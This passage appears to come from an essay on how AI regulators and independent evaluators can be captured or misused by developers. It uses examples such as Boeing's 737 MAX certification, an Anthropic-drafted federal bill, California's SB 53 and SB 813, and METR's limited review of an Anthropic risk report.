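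Regulators can come to depend on the companies too, mainly for expertise. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. AI regulators will have to compete for staff with the firms they oversee. Hashim reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science, and that several well-known outside experts had recently joined the leading developers. Officials who hope to do the same have a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

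Companies also help write the rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on the blog thezvi, discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, said the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the executive branch to block a model. Amodei agreed that this and some other episodes "could have been handled better", but pointed out that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, argued for a stronger version of it, and called in June for the government to have the power to block releases. Both accounts can be accurate, since a company may want a regulator to exist and also want to draft its powers. Any rule that only a large company can afford to follow may also shut out smaller rivals.

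Approval also has commercial value, especially when it comes from a reputable evaluator. Anthropic could truthfully have told customers in May that an independent evaluator agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of this kind, without mentioning that the evaluator thought the company's evidence was inadequate. The drug trials in the Cochrane review show a similar mismatch between results and conclusions. METR made selective quotation a little harder by grading each claim separately on its reasoning, its supporting information and whether METR agreed with it.

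The temptation would be greater if approval brought legal benefits. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, at first offered developers a defence against some lawsuits if a licensed body had certified them. Such a certificate would be worth buying even if no customer read it, and a lenient verifier could charge more for it than a strict one.

Customers can also mistake a narrow review for a broad one. Anyone who heard that outsiders had examined Anthropic's February report might have assumed that they had looked at its protections against biological weapons, which were switched off for thousands of contractors at the time. METR had said in a footnote that it hadn't reviewed the sections on those protections. A regulator could require every evaluator to state on the first page what it didn't review.
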